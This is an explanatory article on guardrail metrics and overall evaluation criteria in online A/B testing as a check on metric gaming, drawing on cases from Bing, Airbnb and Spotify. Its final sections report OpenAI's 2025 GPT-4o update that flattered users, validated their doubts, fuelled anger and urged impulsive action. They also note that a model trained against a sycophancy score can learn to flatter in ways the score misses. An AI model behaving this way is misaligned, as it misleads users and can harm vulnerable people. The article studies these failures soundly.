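# Guardrail metrics and the overall evaluation criterion as a check on metric gaming

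## What the overall evaluation criterion and guardrail metrics are, and the experiments that showed the need for them

A guardrail metric is a number that a company will not allow to worsen by more than a set amount while it tries to improve another. An overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure a company agrees on in advance for judging whether a change to its product is an improvement. Both are used in A/B testing, which is how most large internet companies decide what to launch. Both are meant to address the problem that a team can often raise a number without doing any of the good the number represents.

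In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, a company randomly splits its users between the existing product (the control) and a changed one (the treatment), logs what both groups do, and compares them. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run more than 20,000 experiments a year, each with over 1,000 metrics. Ron Kohavi worked on data mining at Amazon and later led experimentation at Microsoft. Much of what outsiders know about the practice comes from papers and talks by him and his colleagues, so the cases below are ones that practitioners chose to share.

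A team's target metric is the number it is trying to raise. The company's real goal, such as still having its customers in five years, takes too long to measure, so the target is nearly always a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

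Kohavi (2016), in the talk *Online Controlled Experiments*, gave a hypothetical example in which 2% of searches on a shopping site return no results. A manager assigns a team to lower that figure, and the team succeeds because a search engine can always return something. Kohavi himself had recently searched Amazon's Prime Now service for "brochure paper" and got toilet paper. He called this gaming the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). Metric gaming, in this sense, means improving a metric in ways that do not serve its goal, or that harm it, and it does not require bad faith. A company that tries thousands of changes and keeps whatever improves a metric will end up keeping some that improve it in these ways.

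Machine learning has a closely related problem. Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score, or reward signal, is a target metric that a training algorithm, rather than a product team, tries to raise, and it too is usually a proxy for the real goal.

### The overall evaluation criterion

The standard definition comes from *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2020 handbook by Kohavi, Diane Tang of Google and Ya Xu of LinkedIn. It defines the OEC as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. The OEC has to be measurable while the experiment runs, and the company has to believe that it causally drives its long-term objectives. One example is active days per user, the number of days during the experiment on which a person visited and did something. The chapter *Metrics for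 Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* also calls for metrics that are timely, and sensitive enough that a real improvement moves them noticeably.

The causal condition rules out some metrics that predict a long-term goal but don't drive it. For example, users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users see more of both and rarely cancel. The number of error messages would predict loyalty quite well, but a team that set out to increase it would harm the product.

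Kohavi and his co-authors took the term "overall evaluation criterion" from Ranjit Roy's 2001 book on the design of experiments and used it in a 2009 survey of web experiments and in later papers. Statisticians would call it the response or dependent variable. The 2020 handbook also cites Roy's advice that an experiment with several objectives should use a single metric, possibly a weighted combination of those objectives.

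A single overall evaluation criterion (OEC) helps a company judge mixed results. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, note that an experiment very frequently improves one important metric and hurts another, and they want the company to decide beforehand how much of one it would trade for the other. They consider profit a poor OEC because a company can increase it next week by raising prices, then lose customers over the following year. They call market share a fine long-term goal but "a terrible short-term criterion", as Microsoft's search engine Bing discovered by accident.

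### Guardrails for the product and guardrails for the experiment

*Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) describes how the metrics in a typical experiment are usually divided. A small number make up the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), which the experimenters try to raise. Some are guardrails, which they try not to hurt, and many are used only for debugging.

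Kohavi, Tang and Xu distinguish organizational guardrails, which protect the business or its users, from trust-related ones. The classic organizational guardrail is page speed. Others are crashes, JavaScript errors and, for a company that sends marketing e-mail, unsubscribes. Revenue per user can also be a guardrail for a team with a different target. A guardrail chosen to offset one particular target is also called a counter-metric.

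Trust-related guardrails check the experiment itself. The main one tests for a sample ratio mismatch, a difference in group sizes that the design does not explain. In a real example from Kohavi's 2016 talk, the design called for an equal split, but the groups came out at 821,588 and 815,482 users, with only 50.2% in the larger one. With 1.6 million users, chance would typically move each group about 640 users away from an even split, and these were off by 3,053. A gap that large should occur by chance less than once in 500,000 experiments, so something had gone wrong, and Kohavi advised against analysing the result any further. Microsoft saw such mismatches every week.

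A mismatch in group sizes can hide a treatment's real effect, as happened in a test on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. The treatment showed 16 rotating slides at the top of the home page instead of the control's 12, and the control looked much better by clicks and page views. But the treatment group held 49.8% of the users instead of 50%. The extra slides had made the heaviest users click so much that Microsoft's filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed the filter, the treatment was the clear winner. User-facing guardrails would not have detected the error, because nothing was wrong with the product.

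### The Bing bug

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper that shares its main title with the later handbook, describe a bug that made a Bing experiment show people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

Bing's executives had set query share (Bing's portion of all searches made on all search engines in a month) and revenue per search as top long-term goals. So breaking the search engine had moved the company's numbers sharply in the direction its leaders wanted. People who did not find their answer searched again, which raised the query count. Users also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the bad results around them. Both effects would fade as users left for a competitor.

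To find a metric that would not reward this, Kohavi and colleagues broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success in an A/B test, because the experimenters set it when they split the traffic. If it differs between groups meant to be the same size, that is a sample ratio mismatch and probably a bug.

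A search engine should let people finish their task quickly, so fewer queries per session ought to be better, though this conflicts with the business goal of more queries. But queries per session also falls when people give up. The paper recommends reducing it only if users complete their task, and task completion is hard to observe.

That leaves sessions per user, which is the factor to raise because satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its OEC. The authors would have preferred to count tasks but had no good way to identify them.

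An invented example shows how total queries can rise even as users start fewer sessions. Suppose each user normally starts 10 sessions a month with 2.0 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. Then the search results get worse. Users now need 2.25 queries per session, and a few are put off, so sessions drop to 9.9 per user. The total is 9.9 × 2.25, or about 22.3 queries, a rise of 11%. A team with queries as its target would launch the change despite the 1% fall in sessions.

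The 2012 paper reports the bug's effect on queries and revenue but gives no figure for sessions, so it does not establish that sessions per user would have exposed the bug. A redesign of Bing for mobile phones, which Kohavi described in 2016, provides better evidence. Sessions per user dropped sharply in the treatment group. The team broke the result down by browser and then by version, and traced the drop to missing code that affected iPhones running iOS 7.

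Sessions per user has a serious drawback as a target, though, because it hardly ever goes up. By Kohavi's count, it improved in only 0.02% of experiments, which is about two a year at the roughly 10,000 annual experiments the handbook gives for Bing. Kohavi and Longbotham add that the metric needs more users than most to detect a given percentage change, and that running the test longer does not make it more sensitive. A team therefore cannot use it to guide weekly work. The team will use a metric that responds faster, such as clicks or revenue, and in practice sessions per user will mostly serve as a guardrail.

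### Two ways to earn more from ads

Revenue from ads can also rise for good reasons. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested making ad headlines longer by joining the title to the first line of text below it. The idea was given low priority and sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, unusually high revenue triggered an automatic alert. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as one that logs revenue twice or one that shows the ads but breaks the rest of the page. This time the increase was real. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and that the result held up when Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period. Key user-experience metrics did not get significantly worse.

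Comparing the headline test with the bug gives a strong reason to look at more than one metric. The bug showed people terrible search results and raised revenue by more than 30%, over twice the 12% gain from the headline change, the best revenue idea in Bing's history. The headline change was believable as an improvement because its user metrics were "not significantly worse", though how reassuring that is depends on how small a drop the test could have detected.

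The site-links test falls between these two cases. Bing wanted to let advertisers add links beneath an ad that took users straight to particular pages of the advertiser's site. The criterion, according to Kohavi (2013) in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, was to raise average revenue per user without degrading key user engagement metrics. Revenue rose, but the user metrics fell, probably because the longer ads pushed the search results down the page. Pages also took longer to load. Bing then reduced the average number of ads per query to offset the extra space each ad took up. Revenue was still higher by tens of millions of dollars a year, and the effect on users was now neutral.

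The first version combined a useful feature with a simple increase in advertising space. The drop in the guardrail metrics for users not only stopped the launch but also led the team to separate the two changes.

### A weight inside the OEC or a limit outside it

A company can handle a trade-off of this kind by assigning the harm a value and subtracting it within the OEC, or by setting a limit that applies however large the gain. Bing did both. Its OEC weighed revenue against sessions per user and several other components. The company also agreed on an average number of pixels per query for ads, and teams then earned as much as they could within that limit. Under this rule, in the version of the site-links test that Kohavi showed in 2016, pages carried an average of three ads with links, compared with four without.

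Amazon's marketing e-mail is the usual example of a price. Each e-mail brings in some purchases, so a team whose target is e-mail revenue has every reason to send more of them. Some recipients get annoyed and unsubscribe, and Amazon can then no longer reach them by e-mail at all. Kohavi (2015), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, cites Amazon's e-mail in advising companies to optimize for the lifetime value of a customer over short-term revenue. His advice on a podcast, which *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi* quotes, was to "model the cost of spamming the users". The formula does this by charging every unsubscribe at the revenue the company expects to lose from it:

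OEC = (revenue − unsubscribes × lifetime loss per unsubscribe) ÷ number of users

Suppose a campaign goes to 100,000 people, brings in $20,000 and causes 2,000 of them to unsubscribe. On revenue alone, it earns 20 cents per user. If each unsubscribe costs $12 in future sales, the OEC is ($20,000 − $24,000) ÷ 100,000, or minus 4 cents, and the company should not have sent the campaign. If each unsubscribe costs only $5, the OEC is plus 10 cents, and the break-even point is $10. How well the OEC protects against harmful campaigns therefore depends on the quality of an estimate of what people would have bought over many years, and a team that wants to send the campaign has an interest in a low estimate.

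A limit needs no such estimate, but it is cruder. Suppose the company allows at most 1% of recipients to unsubscribe. The campaign above, at 2%, would fail even if it had earned a million dollars. Another campaign that earns $5,000 and loses 900 people would pass, although losing those people costs the company $10,800 at $12 each. The limit ignores any harm below 1%, while the weighted formula accepts any amount of harm if the gain is large enough. Neither helps if the team lowers the unsubscribe count by making the link harder to find, because the count is itself a proxy for annoyance.

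### Weeks of data and years of consequences

An A/B test can show that a change moved the OEC, but that doesn't establish that the OEC moves the long-term goal. The handbook's definition requires only that people believe it does. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest an OEC that a company can measure in about two weeks. In the invented search example, suppose that sessions keep falling by 1% a month as people gradually leave. Queries per user would stay above the old level of 20 until the twelfth month, so a test of queries would look like a success whether it ran for two weeks or six months.

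Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues discuss several errors that longer experiments introduce in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. Websites often recognize a visitor by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so someone who deletes it comes back as a new user and may land in the other group. People who dislike a change leave, so the later averages describe those who stayed. The researchers warn that a long-term result may reflect such problems more than any true difference between the versions.

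A common compromise is to judge a change by early indicators and keep a holdout, a group of users who go without the change for longer, to check whether the slower metrics show the same result. Bing kept 10% of eligible users out of its experiments and changed the group once a year. A holdout can reveal that an early indicator was misleading, but only after most users have had the change for some time.

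Some effects still can't be measured. The first factor in Bing's formula, users per month, depends partly on whether a better search engine attracts new people. Kohavi and colleagues assume that it does, because no split of existing traffic can measure it. Users can also be satisfied without the logs showing it. Bing revised its OEC every year as its understanding improved, but in 2016 Kohavi said that it still had no good way to measure instant answers, where the results page answers the question and the user leaves without clicking.

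## How guardrails are tested and how often they stop a launch

The evidence that Bing's longer ad headlines did not harm users was that key user metrics had not got significantly worse. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than 5% of the time. With few users, chance produces large differences quite often, so real harm is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A team that hopes to find no significant harm can therefore improve its odds by running a small test.

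*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on MSN in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. A true change of that size would matter to a business like MSN. But the confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, extended about 5% in either direction, so page views could have fallen by 4% without the team knowing.

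Power is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it was designed to reach when that conclusion is true. The MSN test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend at least 80% power, for guardrails as well as the OEC, to detect changes large enough to matter to the business. For a typical Bing experiment in the United States, that meant running the test on at least 10% of users for a week.

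A non-inferiority test goes further by requiring the experimenter to show that a change is safe enough. Before the test, the experimenter sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening of the guardrail they will accept. The guardrail passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, which is harder to do with a small test. The MSN test would have failed with a margin of 1%, because its interval included losses of almost 5%.

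### Spotify's decision rule

The music-streaming company Spotify uses non-inferiority tests in a rule that turns an experiment's results into a single recommendation. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the rule and its mathematics. Let δ be the true effect of a change on a metric, positive when the metric improves, and let m be the margin. The null hypothesis is assumed true until the data contradict it.

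| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if significant |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority (target metrics) | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0: the metric improved |
| Non-inferiority (guardrails) | δ ≤ −m | δ > −m: any loss is smaller than the margin |
| Deterioration (targets, guardrails and some other metrics) | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0: the metric got worse |

Spotify's rule is to launch only if at least one target metric is significantly better, every guardrail is significantly non-inferior, no metric is significantly worse, and no quality test finds a fault in the experiment, such as a sample ratio mismatch. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case people are just switching from podcasts to music. The team also tests both metrics, and the share of users whose app crashes, for deterioration.

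Running many tests normally requires a stricter standard for each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Spotify applies a stricter standard to its target metrics because an improvement in any one of them can justify a launch. With S target metrics and an accepted false-positive rate of α, Spotify tests each metric at α/S.

The guardrails need no such correction, because they must all pass for a change to launch. If α is 5% and a change truly harms one of five guardrails by the full margin, it can launch only if that guardrail's test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other four tests can only reduce the chance of a launch.

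Requiring every guardrail to pass does make it harder to launch good changes. If five independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With ten guardrails, the figure is 11%. To fix this, let β be the accepted probability of rejecting a good change and G the number of guardrails. Each guardrail test, and each test of a target metric, then needs a power of

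1 − β/(G + 1)

The extra 1 counts the requirement that a target metric improve. The formula splits β equally among the requirements. The chance of failing at least one can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below β even if the metrics are correlated. With β at 20% and five guardrails, each test needs 96.7% power. For experiments with no target metric, the formula is 1 − β/G, which gives 96%. At 96% each, a harmless change passes five independent guardrails about 82% of the time.

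Deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change by mistake. If their combined false-positive rate is α₋, which must be smaller than β, the full rule requires a power of

1 − (β − α₋)/((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

This comes to 97.4% for five guardrails when α₋ is 5%. Schultzberg and colleagues tested the rule on simulated experiments with five target metrics and five guardrails, running 100,000 for each setting. When all the metrics were independent, the rule approved 26% of good changes without correction and 86% with full correction. It approved only about 4% of changes that had no effect.

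The correction requires a larger sample. Under the usual sample-size formula, raising power from 80% to 96.7% takes nearly twice as many users, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when it would need too large a sample. Noisy metrics are therefore the most likely to be left out, including sessions per user, Bing's best measure of whether people come back.

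The experimenter also chooses the margin, and a wide one is easy to satisfy. Deterioration tests are partly a defence against this. Suppose a team sets a margin of 2%, and a very large experiment measures a loss of 1%, give or take 0.2%. The loss is clearly smaller than the margin, so the guardrail passes its non-inferiority test. It is also clearly greater than zero, so the deterioration test blocks the launch.

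### What guardrails have stopped at Airbnb and Spotify

Airbnb built its guardrails to catch changes that help one team's metrics and hurt another's. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which summarizes an account by the Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three of them. The impact guardrail flags an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold t. The power guardrail requires the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a result) to be less than a fraction of t, such as 0.8t. The third guardrail applies to the most sensitive metrics, such as revenue, and flags any statistically significant loss, however small. Flagged experiments go to the affected teams for review.

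Airbnb can set t higher for a change that reaches fewer users, because the experiment would otherwise take too long to satisfy the power guardrail. This avoids delaying development but allows larger losses among the affected users.

The impact guardrail is more lenient than a non-inferiority test with a margin of t because it compares t with the measured loss rather than with the largest loss that fits the data. If the standard error is 0.8t, the impact guardrail will miss a true loss of t half the time. It will miss a true loss of 2t about 11% of the time and flag a harmless change just as often.

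The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and after review Airbnb stopped about five that teams had wanted to launch. The other 20 or so may have been false alarms, or the teams may have decided that the gain was worth the loss. InfoQ doesn't give the total number of experiments, so the share flagged or stopped is unknown. The number flagged also doesn't show how many harmful changes passed. To estimate that, Airbnb would have to measure a sample of the approved changes again, with more users or over a longer period.

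Spotify has published a much higher figure. According to Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, the company reverses 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics show that something got worse. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* puts the total at more than 10,000 experiments a year, which would mean over 4,000 reversals. But Rydberg's explanation of the figure also includes changes that failed to improve their target and changes whose benefit was too small to justify the added complexity. Rydberg's article is also marketing for Confidence, the experimentation software that Spotify sells.

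Spotify's *Beyond Winning* offers a partial check on the 42% figure. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, around 12% of experiments find an improvement without any regression. Around 64% produce what Spotify calls learning, which includes improvements, regressions, and neutral results from tests with enough power. Regressions and conclusive neutral results therefore make up about 52% of experiments. If all of the 42% were regressions, only about 10% of experiments would be conclusive and neutral. This is possible, but given Rydberg's explanation, the share stopped by guardrails alone is probably lower than 42%.

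The remaining 36% or so had faulty setups, ended early, or had too little data. Spotify doesn't count a neutral result as learning if even one metric lacked power. Teams could still game the learning rate by planning tests to detect only larger effects, because more of their results would count as conclusive while they found out less. Spotify therefore suggests guardrails for the learning rate too, including the precision of the estimates and the number of experiments completed.

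### Checking that a metric responds to harm

A guardrail can also pass because the metric doesn't respond to the harm. If an app stops recording crashes, both groups will appear to have almost none, and the crash guardrail will pass.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a new drug is about as good as an old one. A trial that can't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one will probably fail to show that the new drug is better. But *Through the looking glass* explains that such a trial may still show non-inferiority, and nothing in its results would reveal the problem. Mixing between the groups has a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Deleted cookies could mix the groups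 in an A/B test in the same way.

One remedy is to try the metric on old experiments whose effect on users is already known. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, describe how Bing did this with more than 100 experiments. A panel of experts and the owner of each experiment labelled it good or bad for users. They tried not to rely only on existing metrics, because that would have favoured the metrics Bing wanted to improve on, so they also drew on user studies and feedback. They didn't rely on whether Bing had launched the change, because Bing sometimes launched changes for other reasons.

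Bing then calculated each metric's label agreement, the share of experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the direction that matched the label. Queries per user and the click rate on ads both matched better when a fall counted as good. The result for queries per user supports the earlier interpretation of the Bing bug. Sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the common metrics, largely because it rarely moved significantly.

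Small changes to a metric's definition could matter a lot. Time to Click measures how long users take to click on a first result. Time to Long Click counts only clicks after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Switching to Time to Long Click tripled agreement with the labels without increasing disagreement, and when the two metrics moved significantly in opposite directions, Time to Long Click was right.

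This is good evidence that a metric can detect kinds of harm a company has seen before, but weaker evidence that it can detect new ones. Dmitriev and Wu also warn that their hand-picked experiments were not a representative sample. Goodhart's law is another reason to be cautious about any metric that later becomes a target.

### When the average hides a loss

A guardrail metric can stay within its limit on average while breaching it in the cases that matter most. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing experiment meant to increase revenue by showing better ads while keeping the number of ads about the same. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and ads per page fell by 0.6%. But the fall came from pages that reloaded when users pressed the back button. On the original results pages, which Bing considered more important, ads per page rose by 0.3%. Bing concluded that the experiment had not met its goal.

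*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a way to check proxies for such problems. The method divides users into segments and compares the proxy's movement in each segment with the long-term effect on all users. It marks a segment as fragile if the two move in opposite directions. It then combines the share of fragile results with two measures of how well the proxy predicts the long-term effect across experiments.

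Amudala tested PROXIMA on 80 simulated A/B tests. Fifty came from splitting up 14 million observations from a Criteo advertising trial, and 30 came from KuaiRec, a dataset of about 7,200 users of a short-video platform. For the best proxies, 13% of segment results were fragile in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Decisions based on these proxies matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

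That agreement is not very impressive, because a company that launched every change would also have scored 98.4%. Judged by the long-term outcome, launching was the right decision for all 50 advertising changes and 29 of the 30 video changes. The best proxies approved all 80, including the one harmful change.

The 68% is also hard to interpret. Amudala did not correct for segments where the sign changes by chance, which is common when segments are small. The comparison is with the long-term effect on everyone, so a proxy that correctly fell among users the change harmed would count as wrong. PROXIMA can help a company choose which users to examine more closely, but these simulations don't show that it would prevent a bad launch.

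### Small losses that add up

Even a perfectly measured guardrail allows harm up to its margin. Suppose a company accepts losses of up to 0.5% on a guardrail metric and makes 20 launches that each truly reduce the metric by 0.4%. Every launch is within the margin, but together they reduce the metric by 7.7%, to 0.996²⁰, or 92.3%, of its original level.

In medicine, this is called bio-creep. A trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B, and nobody compares C with A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margins partly on the earlier trials that compared the older drug with a placebo.

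Deterioration tests help when experiments are very large. An experiment precise enough for a true loss of 0.4% to pass the non-inferiority test almost every time would also detect the loss, so the deterioration test would block the change. But if each experiment is just large enough to give the non-inferiority test 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, a deterioration test at the same 5% rate adds nothing, because any result that fails it also fails the non-inferiority test. Under these assumptions, a change with a true loss of 0.4% passes about 13% of the time, and one with a true loss of 0.1% passes about 63% of the time.

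So very small losses are the most likely to accumulate, but they matter only after many launches. Large companies launch often enough for that to happen. Spotify ran 520 experiments in a year on its mobile home screen alone. If 12% of them led to launches and each launch lowered a guardrail metric by 0.1%, the metric would fall by about 6% that year.

If small effects on a guardrail were random, they would offset each other across launches. Losses build up when raising the target metric tends to hurt the guardrail, as it often does with ads and search results. A team that keeps choosing the changes that raise its target most will then tend to use up some of the guardrail's margin each time.

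A holdout group can reveal the total loss. If some users get none of the 20 launches in the first example, comparing them with everyone else shows a single loss of 7.7%, nearly large enough for even the small MSN test to detect reliably. Bing's yearly holdout allows this kind of comparison. But users in the holdout also miss the improvements, and the total doesn't identify which launches caused the loss.

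Withholding a single feature from some users is less often worthwhile. *SQR* (2018), a paper on balancing speed, quality and risk in online experiments, reports that most long-term holdouts end "without any learning". It recommends them only when the company has a clear question, such as whether people need time to discover a feature or whether a large early gain will last.

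## Guardrails on deployed AI products

Companies that run AI chatbots also use A/B tests to choose between model versions. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, largely because it had done well in an A/B test. Within days OpenAI withdrew the update for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published the following week, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

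### What OpenAI checked before the launch

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

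The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
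| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. When good metrics conflicted with the impressions of a few testers, the company relied on the metrics.

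The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the rollout reached far more people in a few days than the A/B test had.

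The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it used some of the same information as the training. OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that earn a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the model was better. Good ratings showed that the training had worked, but they were little help in detecting what it had made worse.

OpenAI is a credible source on what its checks left out, since it knows its own process and the admission is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no results from a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. It also gave no figures for the A/B test.

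### Users who came back more often

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Before that A/B test, engineers had made many candidate updates and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

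HH therefore did better on a measure very similar to sessions per user, which Bing relied on as a sign of satisfied users. But people can recognize bad search results like those in the Bing bug and go elsewhere, while a person who enjoys flattery has no such reason to leave, so a guardrail on return visits would have let HH through.

Usage already looked like a doubtful proxy for wellbeing. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

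The two accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy as well as a vague feeling that something was wrong.

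Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If GG was the control in the A/B test, its level of sycophancy would have been the baseline for a sycophancy guardrail. Avoiding this requires a fixed limit or a comparison with an older model, which is much the same remedy as for bio-creep in drug trials.

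The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The newspaper does not attribute these cases to HH, which was live for only a few days.

### A missing metric and a warning without a veto

OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy, and it let the A/B test overrule the people who had noticed a problem. These were separate failures.

OpenAI could have added a sycophancy metric, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. But a metric might not have been enough under OpenAI's process at the time. OpenAI already evaluated models for deception and hallucination (making up facts), and it used the results mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it would have weighed the score against evidence that users liked the model. To make the score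 a guardrail, OpenAI would also have had to decide in advance how much sycophancy would block a launch.

The testers warned about the right harm, but no rule gave their warning any particular weight. A veto for testers would have stopped HH, but it would probably also have stopped some good updates. The post-mortem does not record how often testers had doubts about a model that turned out to be fine, so this one case is not much evidence of how reliable their judgement is.

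### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to expert testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

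OpenAI later published sycophancy measurements in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On an offline test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. That makes the score a target, and a model can learn to avoid the flattery that the score detects while still flattering in other ways. The figures from real conversations are more reassuring than the offline test, but the system card does not explain how OpenAI judged those responses. Some outside evidence also suggests improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than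 GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, according to employees who spoke to the Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's chief executive wanted "better use of user signals". The Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, also reported that engineers had kept relying on users' preferences between paired answers after GPT-4o's success, although some staff warned that overusing them could make a model unsafe. These reports show that the commercial incentive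 behind HH survived it, but not that sycophancy came back.

In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, includes an evaluation of this kind, using simulated conversations in which a difficult user talks at length about self-harm. The share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop, and the share of unacceptable responses tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI launched the model anyway, reporting that undesirable responses had not increased in its online experiments and that it would keep monitoring.

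As in April 2025, good online results outweighed a warning from another check. But this time the online experiments measured the harm itself rather than user satisfaction, and OpenAI published the conflicting results. The offline conversations are also deliberately hard, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

The card gives no sample size or margin for the online result, so readers can't judge the test's power to detect an increase in harm. Suppose each group in a test has a million conversations, one in 1,000 of them concerns self-harm, and the old model handles 1% of those badly. The old model would have 10 bad conversations, and a new model that is 50% worse would have about 15. Chance alone often produces a gap of five between numbers that small. "We did not observe an increase" is therefore weakest as evidence about rare, serious harms, both here and in most A/B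 tests on chatbots.

The August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the improvement of 2025 lasted. More general evidence is mixed. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots repeated obvious falsehoods after users pushed back a few times. It also includes the university's comment that AI companies have since made substantial changes. A Russian news article by Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reports a Stanford study that found language models increasingly tend to agree with users. Neither source isolates the effect of OpenAI's new process. The promise to block a launch on testers' judgement alone is even harder for outsiders to check, because companies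 rarely announce the models they decided not to release.

### AgentX, where agents propose and judge the tests

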